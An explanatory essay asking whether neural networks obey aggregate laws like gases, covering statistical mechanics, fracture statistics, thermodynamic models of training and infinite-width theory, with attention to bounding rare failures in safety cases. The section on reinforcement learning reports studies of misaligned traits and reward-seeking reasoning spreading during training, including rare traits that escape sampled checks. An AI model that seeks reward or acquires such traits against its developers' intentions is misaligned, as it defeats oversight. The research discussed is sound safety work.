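# Are neural networks predictable in aggregate, as gases are?

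## What makes a gas predictable, and what would be the equivalent in a neural network?

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that explains the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its atoms and molecules. Nobody can follow all the molecules in a bottle of air, but an engineer can calculate the pressure on the bottle's walls from the amount of air, its volume and its temperature. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, are also hard to predict from their details. A large one contains billions of adjustable numbers, and its developers can read every one of them but still cannot, in general, work out from them what the network will do. Some researchers hope that networks, like gases, obey simple laws on average. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why gases are predictable, and having many parts is only part of the reason.

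### Averages over many molecules

Physicists describe a gas at two levels, microscopic and macroscopic. Its microstate is the position and velocity of every molecule. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, so the microstate is a list of some 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. A macroscopic quantity, such as pressure or temperature, is a single number that summarises all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes a framework that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, in which each microstate determines one macroscopic state, but a vast number of microstates share the same one. Swapping two molecules, for example, doesn't change the pressure.

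The summary is steady because of the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent quantities settles near its expected value as their number grows. Each molecule in the litre is equally likely to be in the left or right half, and in a thin gas its position hardly depends on the others, so the count on the left behaves like the number of heads in N coin tosses, with an expected value of N/2 and a standard deviation of √N/2. Relative to the expected value, the fluctuation is 1/√N, which for 2.5 × 10²² molecules is about 6 × 10⁻¹², or roughly one part in a hundred billion. The mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin built his 1943 treatment of the subject on this effect. In the introduction, which MacTutor's *A I Khinchin* reproduces, he remarked that the huge number of particles makes the usual differential equations unworkable but is exactly what is needed to apply the theory of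 probability. The aim of that theory is to find laws that depend comparatively little on what the individual objects are like.

Large deviation theory deals with cases where an average differs from its expected value by far more than it usually does. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (Touchette, 2008) starts with a string of n random bits, which is the same problem as the half-full box. The probability that a fraction r of the bits are ones is roughly exp(−nI(r)), where I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). This "rate function" is zero at r = ½ and positive everywhere else, so the probability of any other fraction falls exponentially as n grows.

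For a fraction that exceeds one half by a small amount ε, the rate function is close to 2ε², and the chance of a fraction at least that large is never more than exp(−2Nε²). To prove this bound, let K be the number of molecules on the left. For any positive t, the chance that K reaches N(½ + ε) is at most the expected value of exp(tK) divided by exp(tN(½ + ε)). The molecules are independent, so that expected value is a product of N identical factors, (1 + eᵗ)/2, and the quotient equals [cosh(t/2) · exp(−tε)] to the power N. Since cosh(x) never exceeds exp(x²/2), the quotient is at most exp(N(t²/8 − tε)), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Nε²).

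Now put in the numbers. The chance that the left half of the litre holds at least 50.1% of the molecules (ε = 0.001) is at most exp(−5 × 10¹⁶), a decimal fraction with about twenty million billion zeros after the point. The size of N does nearly all the work here, as smaller systems show:

| Number of molecules | Typical relative fluctuation | Upper bound on the chance of 50.1% or more on the left |
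|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1% | 0.98 |
| 10⁶ | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01% | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 2.5 × 10²² | 6 × 10⁻¹² | exp(−5 × 10¹⁶) |

The mean and variance of the parts are enough to predict small fluctuations of their average, but predictions of large ones from the same information can be badly wrong, which the coin-toss case doesn't show. Touchette compares averages of quantities that follow a bell curve with averages of quantities that follow an exponential distribution. Close to the expected value, both averages fluctuate in the same bell-shaped way, but far from it they differ. Suppose both kinds of quantity have a mean and variance of 1, and we average a hundred of each. Touchette's rate functions give a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² that the average comes out near 2 for the bell curve and 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the exponential, which is more than a hundred million times larger.

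### The tail for a single molecule

A tail is the rare, extreme end of a distribution. The bound above concerns the tail of an average over the whole gas. We also know from physics the tail for a single molecule picked at random, which is a different distribution.

Molecules in the same gas move at very different speeds. For nitrogen at room temperature, the most probable speed is about 420 metres per second. Under the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the share of molecules that exceed x times the most probable speed is erfc(x) + (2x/√π) exp(−x²), where erfc, the complementary error function, is a tail area of the bell curve. At x = 5, this share is about 8 in 10¹¹. A litre of air still contains some two trillion molecules this fast, enough for their number to stay constant to within one part in a million. By the same formula, the fastest molecule in the litre at a typical moment moves at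 a little over seven times the most probable speed.

The average energy of the molecules in a gas sets only a loose limit on how many can be very fast. The mean kinetic energy is 1.5 times the energy of a molecule at the most probable speed, and a molecule at five times that speed has 25 times the energy. So at most 6% of the molecules can be that fast, since a larger share would need more energy than the gas contains. The mean alone can't give a tighter limit, because a gas with 94% of its molecules at rest and 6% at exactly five times the most probable speed would have the same average energy as ordinary air. The true share is almost a billion times smaller than this limit.

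Physicists know the tail of the distribution because they derive the entire distribution. Boltzmann divided the possible states of one molecule into small cells and counted the ways of arranging all the molecules among the cells for a given total energy. The distribution with the most arrangements has αexp(−βEᵢ) molecules in a cell of energy Eᵢ, where α and β are constants that depend on the number of molecules and the temperature. This derivation assumes that molecules do not interact, so it works for dilute gases but not for liquids or solids (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A second derivation allows any short-range force between the particles. *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics* (Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook version, which treats all microstates of the same total energy as equally likely and sums over the possible states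 of every particle except one. For large N, the momentum p of the remaining particle then has a distribution proportional to exp(−βp²/2m), where m is its mass. Both derivations get the exponential tail from mechanics and counting, without observations of fast molecules.

### The conditions, and matter that fails them

Khinchin's theorem assumes that the quantity being predicted is what he called a sum function, a sum of one term per particle, like kinetic energy or pressure. The share of molecules above a given speed also qualifies, since each molecule contributes a one or a zero. The theorem compares the quantity's average over a long stretch of time with its average over all microstates of the same energy. Up to constants, at most a fraction N^(−1/4) of starting states give a relative difference of more than N^(−1/4) between the two averages. For the litre of air, N^(−1/4) is about 2.5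 × 10⁻⁶. This guarantee is much weaker than the coin-toss bound, but proving it requires no detailed knowledge of how the particles move.

For a gas to be predictable in aggregate, it must have many parts, the quantity being predicted must be a sum over them, and the parts must depend on one another only weakly. Khinchin's proof used particles that do not interact, and Mazur and van der Linden later extended it to short-range forces. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) interprets this physically to mean that a body with short-range forces behaves as if it consisted of many components that do not interact. Dependence across the whole system, however, can keep the average fluctuating no matter how many parts there are. If every pair among N parts has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is the variance of one part times (1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)), and the second term does not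 shrink as N grows. With a correlation of just 1% between all pairs, the average fluctuates about a tenth as much as a single part, whether there are a million parts or 10²².

Each part's share of the total must also be near 1/N. If one part carries half the weight, the average fluctuates at least half as much as that part does on its own, however many other parts there are.

The condition of weak dependence fails at phase transitions. The correlation length of a material is the distance over which its parts influence one another. Far from a transition, this length is short, so a large sample consists of nearly independent blocks, and the relative variance of a macroscopic quantity shrinks in inverse proportion to the volume. *Random walks and polymers in the presence of quenched disorder* describes how this fails at the transition, where the correlation length becomes larger than any sample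 and there are no independent blocks to average over.

Comparing samples matters most for disordered materials, because two pieces of the same alloy never have their atoms in the same arrangement. A quantity is self-averaging if it comes out nearly the same in every large sample of a random system, so that measuring one sample is enough. The usual test, given in *Directed polymers and Randomness*, is how the relative variance across samples changes as N grows. The quantity is strongly self-averaging if the relative variance falls as 1/N, weakly self-averaging if it falls more slowly, and not self-averaging if it levels off at a constant. *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* lists a known case of failure, the electrical conductivity of a random mixture of conducting and insulating links at the percolation threshold, where the conducting links only just connect one side to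 the other. Self-averaging can also fail well away from any threshold. In spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms pull their neighbours in randomly conflicting directions, it is absent throughout the low-temperature phase, according to *Rugged free-energy landscapes in disordered spin systems* (2011). Each quantity still has to be tested separately, because even in spin glasses the energy per atom settles to a common value in large samples, while measures of how the atoms have ordered themselves do not.

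The remaining condition is equilibrium, which means that the system has had time to reach the state the theory describes. In a computer experiment of the 1950s, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and the programmer Mary Tsingou simulated a chain of slightly nonlinear springs with all its energy in one mode of vibration. They expected the energy to spread evenly over the modes, but it did not, even over long runs. Lucente and colleagues say that the problem is still open seventy years later, but they argue that physicists have tended to require more of the dynamics than they need to. A chain of perfectly linear springs is not chaotic and never exchanges energy between its modes, yet they find that the momentum of a single particle in it still approaches the Maxwell-Boltzmann form as the chain grows. They conclude, following Khinchin, that a large N and the right kind of question matter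 more than the details of the dynamics. Critics of this argument, including the philosophers Roman Frigg and Jos Uffink, object that only its dynamics can force a system from an unusual state to a usual one. The spring experiment supports this objection for systems that start far from equilibrium.

### Stiffness and strength

Even an ordinary chain has one property that self-averages and another that does not. Its stretch under a given load is the sum of the stretches of its links, so long chains of the same make and length stretch by about the same amount. The load at which it snaps depends on its weakest link, so that load does not average out over the links.

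The same holds for solids. Kawamura, Hatano and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical Physics of Fracture, Friction and Earthquake*, explain that the stiffness of a disordered solid self-averages because all the load-bearing paths contribute to it. Its breaking strength depends on the most dangerous crack, and most of the smaller cracks hardly affect it. Weibull (1951), in *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability*, gives the formula for a chain of n links, which survives a given load with probability (1 − P)ⁿ if each link fails with probability P. If P is 0.001, a chain of ten links fails about 1% of the time, and a chain of a thousand links 63% of the time. Adding links makes failure more likely, whereas it would make failure less likely if strength depended on the average link.

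Alava, Nukala and Zapperi (2009) recount in *Size effects in statistical fracture* that Leonardo da Vinci noticed longer wires carry less weight. They show that if the chance that a link fails under a small stress σ grows as σ to the power μ, the average strength of a chain of N links falls as N^(−1/μ). With μ = 10, a specimen a thousand times larger is about half as strong, though a stiffness test would show no change in the material.

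Mäkinen, Taloni and colleagues (2026) examined both properties in *Elastic softening and fracture in randomly perforated solids* by pulling 96 sheets of acrylic plastic until they broke. They had laser-cut between 320 and 1,600 tiny holes in random patterns into 88 of the sheets and left eight intact. At each density of holes, stiffness followed a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.13 gigapascals. Describing the breaking stress required a Weibull-type formula with two competing causes of failure, flaws in the plastic itself and stress at the edges of the holes. The experiment also shows that a theory can get the value of an average wrong even when that average behaves regularly. Stiffness fell steadily as the number of holes increased, but about seven times faster than the standard theory for round holes predicts, apparently because the laser had left notches and some of the holes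 had merged.

The distribution of material strength has no derivation comparable to the Maxwell-Boltzmann one for gases. Weibull called it "utterly hopeless" to expect a theoretical basis for distributions of such properties, including his own formula. He advised engineers to choose a simple function, test it, and keep it until they found a better one. Alava and colleagues add that the low end of the strength distribution is hard to sample, and that cracks affect one another over long distances, which undermines the assumption of independent links.

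They also describe a bundle of parallel fibres, each with its own random breaking point, whose strength can behave like an average. If the load of a broken fibre spreads equally over all the survivors, the strength per fibre follows a bell curve whose width shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of fibres, and a large bundle is as predictable as a gas. If the load passes only to the nearest neighbours, one break overloads the fibres beside it, and the strength per fibre falls towards zero as 1/log N. The two cases differ only in how the failure of one fibre affects the others, so counting the fibres and measuring them one at a time would not show which kind of bundle one had.

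### Networks, and three kinds of average

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

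Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss, a measure of error. A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over tokens and measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% would have a loss of 2 nats. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

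A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a score, usually the share a model answers correctly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It may have to rule out failures too rare to noticeably change any average.

The weights of a network are its microstate, and the average loss is the most obvious macroscopic quantity. A network is in one way easier to study than a gas, because anyone who trains it can record every weight at every step, and nobody can do that for the molecules in a gas. The match is loose in other ways. For example, "average" can mean at least three things here.

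An average *over neurons or weights* is taken across the parts of one network, so it is the most like an average over molecules. But a network has far fewer parts than a gas. For a layer of ten thousand neurons, 1/√N is 1%, which is the top row of the table above. The parts may also not be independent. The programmer draws the initial weights independently, but training then adjusts them all together to serve one goal.

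*Over inputs and outputs.* Here the network is fixed, and the average is taken over the texts or questions it receives, and over its answers if it picks them at random. If the questions are drawn independently from one source, the law of large numbers applies, and ten thousand of them are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about half a percentage point. The same would be true of a table of random answers. The law lets us measure the average precisely but doesn't let us predict it beforehand, and the measurement does not carry over to questions from another source.

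An average over training runs covers networks that differ only in their random seeds, as samples of an alloy differ in the arrangement of their atoms. A property of a network is self-averaging if nearly every seed gives the same value, so that a single run is representative. Mathematicians who study random materials call an average for one fixed sample quenched, and an average that also covers the sample's random make-up annealed. For a network, the quenched average is over inputs with the weights held fixed, and the annealed average is also over the random choice of weights.

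A network's score can be predictable even when its individual mistakes are not. Suppose that a hundred networks, each trained from a different seed, take the same hundred-question test, and each gets just one question wrong, a different one for each network. Every network scores 99%, so the score is perfectly self-averaging, and 99% of the networks answer any given question correctly. But each network fails one question every time, and you can't tell which question from either figure. Someone who uses only one of these networks and depends on the question it fails will get a wrong answer every time, despite the high average.

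The general hope is that a few macroscopic quantities of networks obey laws that people can find and use without first decoding the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls the research programme based on this hope learning mechanics, and lists rigorous foundations for AI safety work among the programme's goals. A law of averages could be enough for properties that resemble stiffness, such as the average loss. A dangerous answer to one unusual request is closer to a crack in a solid. To bound such failures the way physics bounds the share of fast molecules, someone would have to derive the far tail of the distribution of a network's behaviour, or show that a network shares its load like the sturdier of the two bundles, so that no single flaw can decide the outcome.

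## Does training obey anything like a gas law?

Robert Boyle found by measurement that a fixed amount of air at a steady temperature shrinks as the pressure on it rises, long before anyone could derive the rule from molecules. Kepler's laws of planetary motion also came before Newton's explanation of them. Simon and colleagues, whose April 2026 paper is the fullest statement of the hope for learning mechanics, think the study of neural networks has reached a similar stage. Experimenters have found several simple formulas that hold across many networks, and theorists can explain some of them.

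### The case for learning mechanics

The paper offers five lines of evidence. First, some simplified networks have exact solutions. In a deep linear network, which lacks the nonlinear function in each neuron, theorists can often calculate the whole course of training, and they find that the network learns the strongest correlations in the data first. Second, other networks become simpler as they grow, so theorists can treat them as infinitely wide, much as physicists treat a gas as infinitely large. Third, measured regularities, such as the scaling laws that link a model's average loss to its size, are the counterpart of Boyle's and Kepler's laws. Fourth, theorists have begun to separate the effects of the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and developers can now tune some of them on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Fifth, networks with different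 designs and training data often develop similar internal representations.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge how selective this list is. They warn that "most macroscopic statistics don't obey a simple and general mathematical law", or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. They also say the field prefers "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". Older machine learning theory supplied guarantees, but mainly for simple models, and deep networks perform much better than those guarantees suggest. Giving up guarantees for accuracy makes sense for someone who wants to train a better model, but less obviously for someone writing a safety case, who needs a limit on the worst outcomes.

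Reviewers on AI safety forums were more confident that some theory will exist than that it will be useful. One complaint was that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts experimenters already knew. The main exception is the rule for carrying learning rates over from small networks to large ones, and engineers could have found that by trial or with a much simpler model. Critics also pointed out that the programme doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit one. Others thought the missing piece is a theory of data, because increasingly sophisticated theories of the learning process have had so little bearing on the largest models.

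The paper had anticipated much of this. On usefulness, Simon and colleagues point to partial theories already used in large models, including scaling laws, the learning-rate rule and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training examples. They agree that the field needs a theory of data, and want one alongside the theory of learning. On individual networks, they answer with an analogy in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes) is its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is its psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from psychology, which concedes most of the point about audits.

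### Pressure, volume and temperature of the weights

The comparison with gases can be exact in at least one case. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, derive the ideal gas law, pV = RT, for the weights of a network in training. For a gas, p is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and R is a constant.

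Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training program picks a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Because each batch is a random sample, its gradient differs from the gradient over all the data, and the difference acts as noise. This noise keeps the weights jittering around a low point of the loss, like a grain of pollen in water. Most developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step.

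The derivation applies to scale-invariant networks, whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Many real networks are nearly scale-invariant because they contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. If we treat the weights as a single vector w of length r, the loss of a scale-invariant network depends only on the direction of w. The gradient is therefore at right angles to w, and both the gradient and its noise shrink as 1/r. With infinitely small steps and no weight decay, r would never change. Simon and colleagues count this among several conservation laws that follow from symmetries of the network, as conservation laws do in physics.

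With real steps, r does change, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the value at which it settles. Weight decay changes r² by about −2ηλr² per step. The gradient step, being at right angles to w, always makes w longer, and adds η² times the squared length of the gradient. When noise makes up most of the gradient, this squared length is on average σ²(d − 1)/r², where d is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction when r = 1. The two effects balance when

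2ηλr² = η²σ²(d − 1)/r², or r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ).

A sixteenfold increase in the learning rate thus doubles the length of w. The gas law is the same balance in other symbols:

| In a gas | In training |
|---|---|
| Microstate | All the weights, w |
| Energy | Loss, L(w) |
| Temperature, T | ησ²/(2r²), from the learning rate and the gradient noise |
| Pressure, p | Weight decay, λ |
| Volume, V | r²/2, half the squared length of w |
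| Gas constant, R | (d − 1)/2 |

Dividing both sides of the balance by 4η turns the left side into λr²/2, which is pV, and the right side into (d − 1)/2 times ησ²/(2r²), which is RT. Boyle's law follows too. Doubling λ and halving η halves the volume and leaves the temperature unchanged.

The match arises because expansion gives both systems more microstates without changing their energy, which for a network is the loss. In an ideal gas the molecules don't interact, so the number of ways to place N of them in a container grows as V to the power N, and a larger container doesn't change their energy. A network's weight vectors of length r form a sphere whose area grows as r to the power d − 1, which is proportional to V to the power R, and a larger sphere doesn't change the loss. Pressure limits the expansion in a gas, and weight decay limits it in a network. Sadrtdinov and colleagues stress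 how different the underlying assumptions are. The weights of a network interact strongly, and scale invariance, rather than an absence of interactions, keeps the loss unchanged as the sphere grows.

They also derive how often training visits each set of weights, assuming that the network is scale-invariant, the gradient noise follows a bell curve, the noise is equally strong in every direction perpendicular to the weight vector w, and the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion. The long-run probability of w is then proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). This is the Gibbs distribution, the general form of the exponential law for molecules in a gas, with the loss L in place of the energy.

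The formula gives a derived tail, which a bound on rare failures would need, but for the wrong quantity, because L is already an average over all the training data. The tail is the share of training time that a network spends in states with a high average loss. Two states with the same average loss get the same probability, even if one has small errors everywhere and the other has a few disastrous ones.

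#### Tests on a real network

Sadrtdinov and colleagues first simulated an artificial loss function with three weights, using noise designed to meet the assumptions. The average loss, the radius and the entropy (a measure of how widely the weights spread out) all matched the formulas. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They cut the network to 43,692 weights, made it fully scale-invariant, and trained it for a million steps at each of many combinations of η and λ.

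The measured radius followed the formula closely, except that it was higher than predicted when η and λ were both large. The derivation leaves out the gradient over the full dataset, which also lengthens w, and correcting for this improves the fit. The noise variance σ² should have been constant but varied with the settings, mainly with the product ηλ, so the researchers had to put measured values into the formula for temperature. At λ = 0.1, the temperature fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again. The researchers suggest that a real gas may be the better comparison, since physicists describe its departures from the ideal law with a correction factor.

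Noise in a real network is also stronger in some directions than in others. Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto had earlier shown that the long-run distribution then keeps its exponential form, but with another function in place of the loss. Nobody has an explicit expression for that function except in special cases such as linear regression, so we can't use the formula to calculate how often training ResNet-18 visits a state with a given loss. This also ruled out repeating two of the four tests from the artificial example.

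The remaining test used a Maxwell relation, one of the equations that link the derivatives of thermodynamic quantities. It predicts that the entropy's response to log η, minus its response to log λ, equals (d − 1)/2. The entropy estimates were noisy, but after smoothing, the two sides agreed to within about 3%. Sadrtdinov and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the thermodynamic view, but it may be weaker because much of it repeats the test of the radius. The total entropy is the entropy of the direction of w plus (d − 1) log r. If the directional entropy depends on η and λ only through their product, it cancels out of the difference, and the formula for the radius supplies the whole (d − 1)/2.

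The radius r, like the pressure of a gas, is predictable largely because it adds up many small random contributions. If the noise were independent and equally strong in all 43,691 directions, its squared length would vary by only about 0.7% from one step to the next, and r also averages over many steps. But r has no direct influence on what the network does. Multiplying every weight of a scale-invariant network by ten increases the "volume" a hundredfold and leaves every answer unchanged. r matters only during training, because a step of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one.

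### The edge of stability

Another law of training concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Simon and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which Jeremy Cohen and others trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the data at every step to avoid noise from random batches. For every learning rate η, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value.

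Suppose the loss along one direction is ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The critical curvature is 2/η, where this multiplier reaches −1. With η = 0.01, that is 200. At a curvature of 150 the multiplier is −0.5, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks. At 210 it is −1.1, so x still changes sign but grows in size by a tenth at every step.

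On a loss of exactly this shape, training would diverge. In a real network the sharpness S depends on the other weights, y, and the loss contains a term ½S(y)x². The gradient of this term with respect to y is ½x² times the gradient of S, so each step also moves y towards lower sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the oscillation. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness can rise again. Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this account in 2022.

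In 2025 Cohen and colleagues predicted the averaged path of the weights. They split the motion into oscillations along the unstable directions and the smooth path left after averaging those oscillations over time. The smooth path runs downhill on the loss plus a penalty for curvature, and the hyperparameters determine the penalty's form and strength. According to Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, this describes the whole course of training well for realistic networks and several optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into steps. So far it does so only when every step uses all the data, but most real training uses random batches. No one has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises, except in simplified cases such as deep linear networks.

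Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The law of large numbers gives no reason to expect a maximum to be steady, so it is a little surprising that sharpness obeys a law at all. Feedback during training keeps it steady, as a thermostat does the temperature of a room, and the learning rate sets the level. In principle, feedback could keep other extremes in check too. But training corrects excess curvature because the excess disturbs it immediately. A bad answer to a question that never comes up in training causes no such disturbance, so there is no feedback to correct it.

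### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

Both laws describe weights, but some recent work looks for laws of behaviour, especially in reinforcement learning (RL), which most language models go through after learning to predict text. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Other traits of those answers can also become more common, including ones nobody intended.

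In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research (a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models), OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down changes in how often a trait appears into the training pressures that cause them, and measures those pressures. The researchers verified it on several RL set-ups and models. They aim to find the pressures that make misaligned traits (ones that run against the developers' intentions) more common, so that developers can address the cause.

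*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to LLM training an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. Under Price's equation, the change in a trait's average level equals the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness, plus a term for differences between parents and offspring. In RL, reward takes the place of fitness. Suppose that a trait appears in 10% of a model's answers, that answers with the trait earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5, and that a round of training reweights answers in proportion to their reward. The trait's share then rises to 11.8%, whether or not the trait caused the higher scores. Predicting the change in a real network also requires the second term, because all the network's answers depend on the same weights, so a change that promotes one answer alters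 others.

Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any trait and any training run. The paper therefore uses it as an accounting method, to track traits that the reward doesn't target. Forecasting with it requires knowing the covariance in advance, which is difficult for rare traits. If the trait in the example had the same advantage but a starting share of one in a million, its odds would grow by a fifth in every round, and after 64 rounds it would appear in more than 10% of answers. Yet in each of the first 23 rounds, a random sample of ten thousand answers would probably contain no case of it, and the measured covariance would then be zero.

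So these laws describe a trait's average prevalence across outputs. Prevalence matters for safety because a bad trait that spreads to most of a model's answers is a serious failure. But a model that misbehaves at random can have the same one-in-a-million rate as a model that misbehaves every time on one question in a million. The second is far more dangerous if somebody finds the question.

*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of how an initially rare tendency can take over during training. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning competes with behaviour that earns high rewards without considering reward. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate at the end. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so it is roughly a power law. The model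 predicts which tendency will dominate, but not how often the other will still appear.

RL also seems to change a model's weights in a regular way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) covers eight language models and seven training algorithms. In each case, a single dominant component of the change in the weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning performance, and this component grew along a nearly straight line. Extrapolating it from early training made the process up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the performance. The extrapolation is useful for forecasting a model's average score, but not its answers to individual questions.

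Laws of training describe the weights, the path they take or how often a trait appears, and seldom what a model does with a particular input. Simon and colleagues include an exception from image generation among the regularities they collect. Diffusion models make pictures out of random noise, and experimenters found that models with quite different architectures turn the same starting noise into almost the same picture. One model's picture can therefore be used to predict what another will make from the same noise. This still requires running the first model, though, and if its picture is bad, the second model will probably produce the same bad picture.

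## What do theories of infinitely wide networks predict?

Boltzmann derived the speeds of molecules by counting the arrangements of a very large number of them. The nearest counterpart for neural networks is a group of theories in which the width, the number of neurons in each layer, grows without bound. These theories go back to the 1980s, when physicists applied the mathematics of spin glasses to much simpler networks.

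### The capacity of a single neuron

In 1987 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a network could memorise with the best possible weights. The problem splits into a separate one for each neuron. A neuron receives N inputs and outputs the sign of their weighted sum. It has stored p patterns if it gives the right sign for every one. Gardner calculated what fraction of all weight settings succeed on a given set of random patterns. For large N this fraction reaches zero at p = 2N, whichever random patterns are used. A popular rule for choosing weights, which John Hopfield proposed in 1982, stops working at about 0.138N patterns, according to Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*.

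A counting formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how sharp the limit is. For inputs with continuous random values, the chance that suitable weights exist equals the chance of at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With N = 10, that chance is 69% for 18 patterns and 33% for 22, so the outcome depends heavily on the patterns. With N = 1,000, suitable weights fail to exist for only about one in a million sets of 1,800 patterns, and they exist for only about one in a hundred thousand sets of 2,200. Capacity is therefore self-averaging, meaning that when N is large it hardly depends on which patterns are drawn.

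Gardner's method, the replica trick, was not rigorous. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, reached the same result by another method, which showed that the calculation assumes weak correlations, both among the weights that fit the patterns and among the constraints that different patterns impose. Predicting the aggregate behavior of a gas requires the same kind of weak dependence. Mézard expected the assumption to fail when the weights can only be +1 or −1, a case whose capacity was still unknown. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi published a rigorous solution for continuous weights in 2003.

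### Quenched and annealed averages

Gardner's fraction, Z, is exponentially small in N, so it can differ by huge factors from one set of patterns to the next, and its average can be misleading. The logarithm of Z grows only in proportion to N and tends to be self-averaging, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains. A quenched calculation takes the logarithm for each fixed set of patterns and then averages. An annealed calculation, which is much easier, averages Z over the patterns and then takes the logarithm.

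An example from *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) shows how much the quenched and annealed values can differ. Suppose N = 100 and Z is e⁻²⁰⁰ for 99% of the pattern sets and e⁻¹⁰⁰ for the remaining 1%. The quenched average of −ln(Z)/N is 1.99, close to the value of 2 for nearly every set. The average of Z is about e⁻¹⁰⁵, almost all of it from the rare 1%, which gives an annealed value of 1.05.

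Failure rates can behave the same way. If one seed in a thousand produces a network that fails on 10% of its inputs, and every other seed produces one that fails on one input in a billion, the average failure rate over seeds and inputs is about one in ten thousand, which is far from the rate of any individual network.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, used both kinds of calculation to predict learning curves, which show how the average error on new examples falls as the number of training examples, P, grows. The P needed to reduce the error by a fixed amount is generally proportional to the number of weights. In networks with smooth responses, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of P. Other networks can jump from poor to perfect performance, much as water freezes. The annealed shortcut was very accurate when some setting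 of the weights could reproduce the target rule exactly. When none could, it generally got the shape of the curve wrong.

### The bell curve in a wide layer

These calculations dealt with a few kinds of simple network. The modern theories cover networks with many layers, and width corresponds to the number of molecules in a gas.

Take a layer of n neurons with inputs z₁, …, zₙ, and let σ be the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. Neuron i in the next layer receives the sum of Wᵢⱼσ(zⱼ) over all j. Before training, the programmer draws the weights Wᵢⱼ independently, with mean zero and variance C/n. For a given state of the first layer, the input to neuron i then has mean zero and variance

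(C/n) × [σ(z₁)² + … + σ(zₙ)²].

This is C times an average over n neurons. By the law of large numbers it settles to a fixed value as n grows, so the variance K in one layer determines the variance in the next:

K(next layer) = C × E[σ(z)²], where z follows a bell curve with variance K.

For the common function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the expected value is K/2, because half the inputs contribute nothing. Setting C = 2 therefore keeps the signal's variance the same through every layer. With C = 1, the variance would halve at each layer and fall to about a millionth of its original value after 20 layers. If every weight had a variance of 1, with no division by n, a layer of a thousand neurons would multiply the signal's variance by 500. The typical size of a starting weight must therefore shrink as 1/√n, a rule engineers have followed since the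 1990s.

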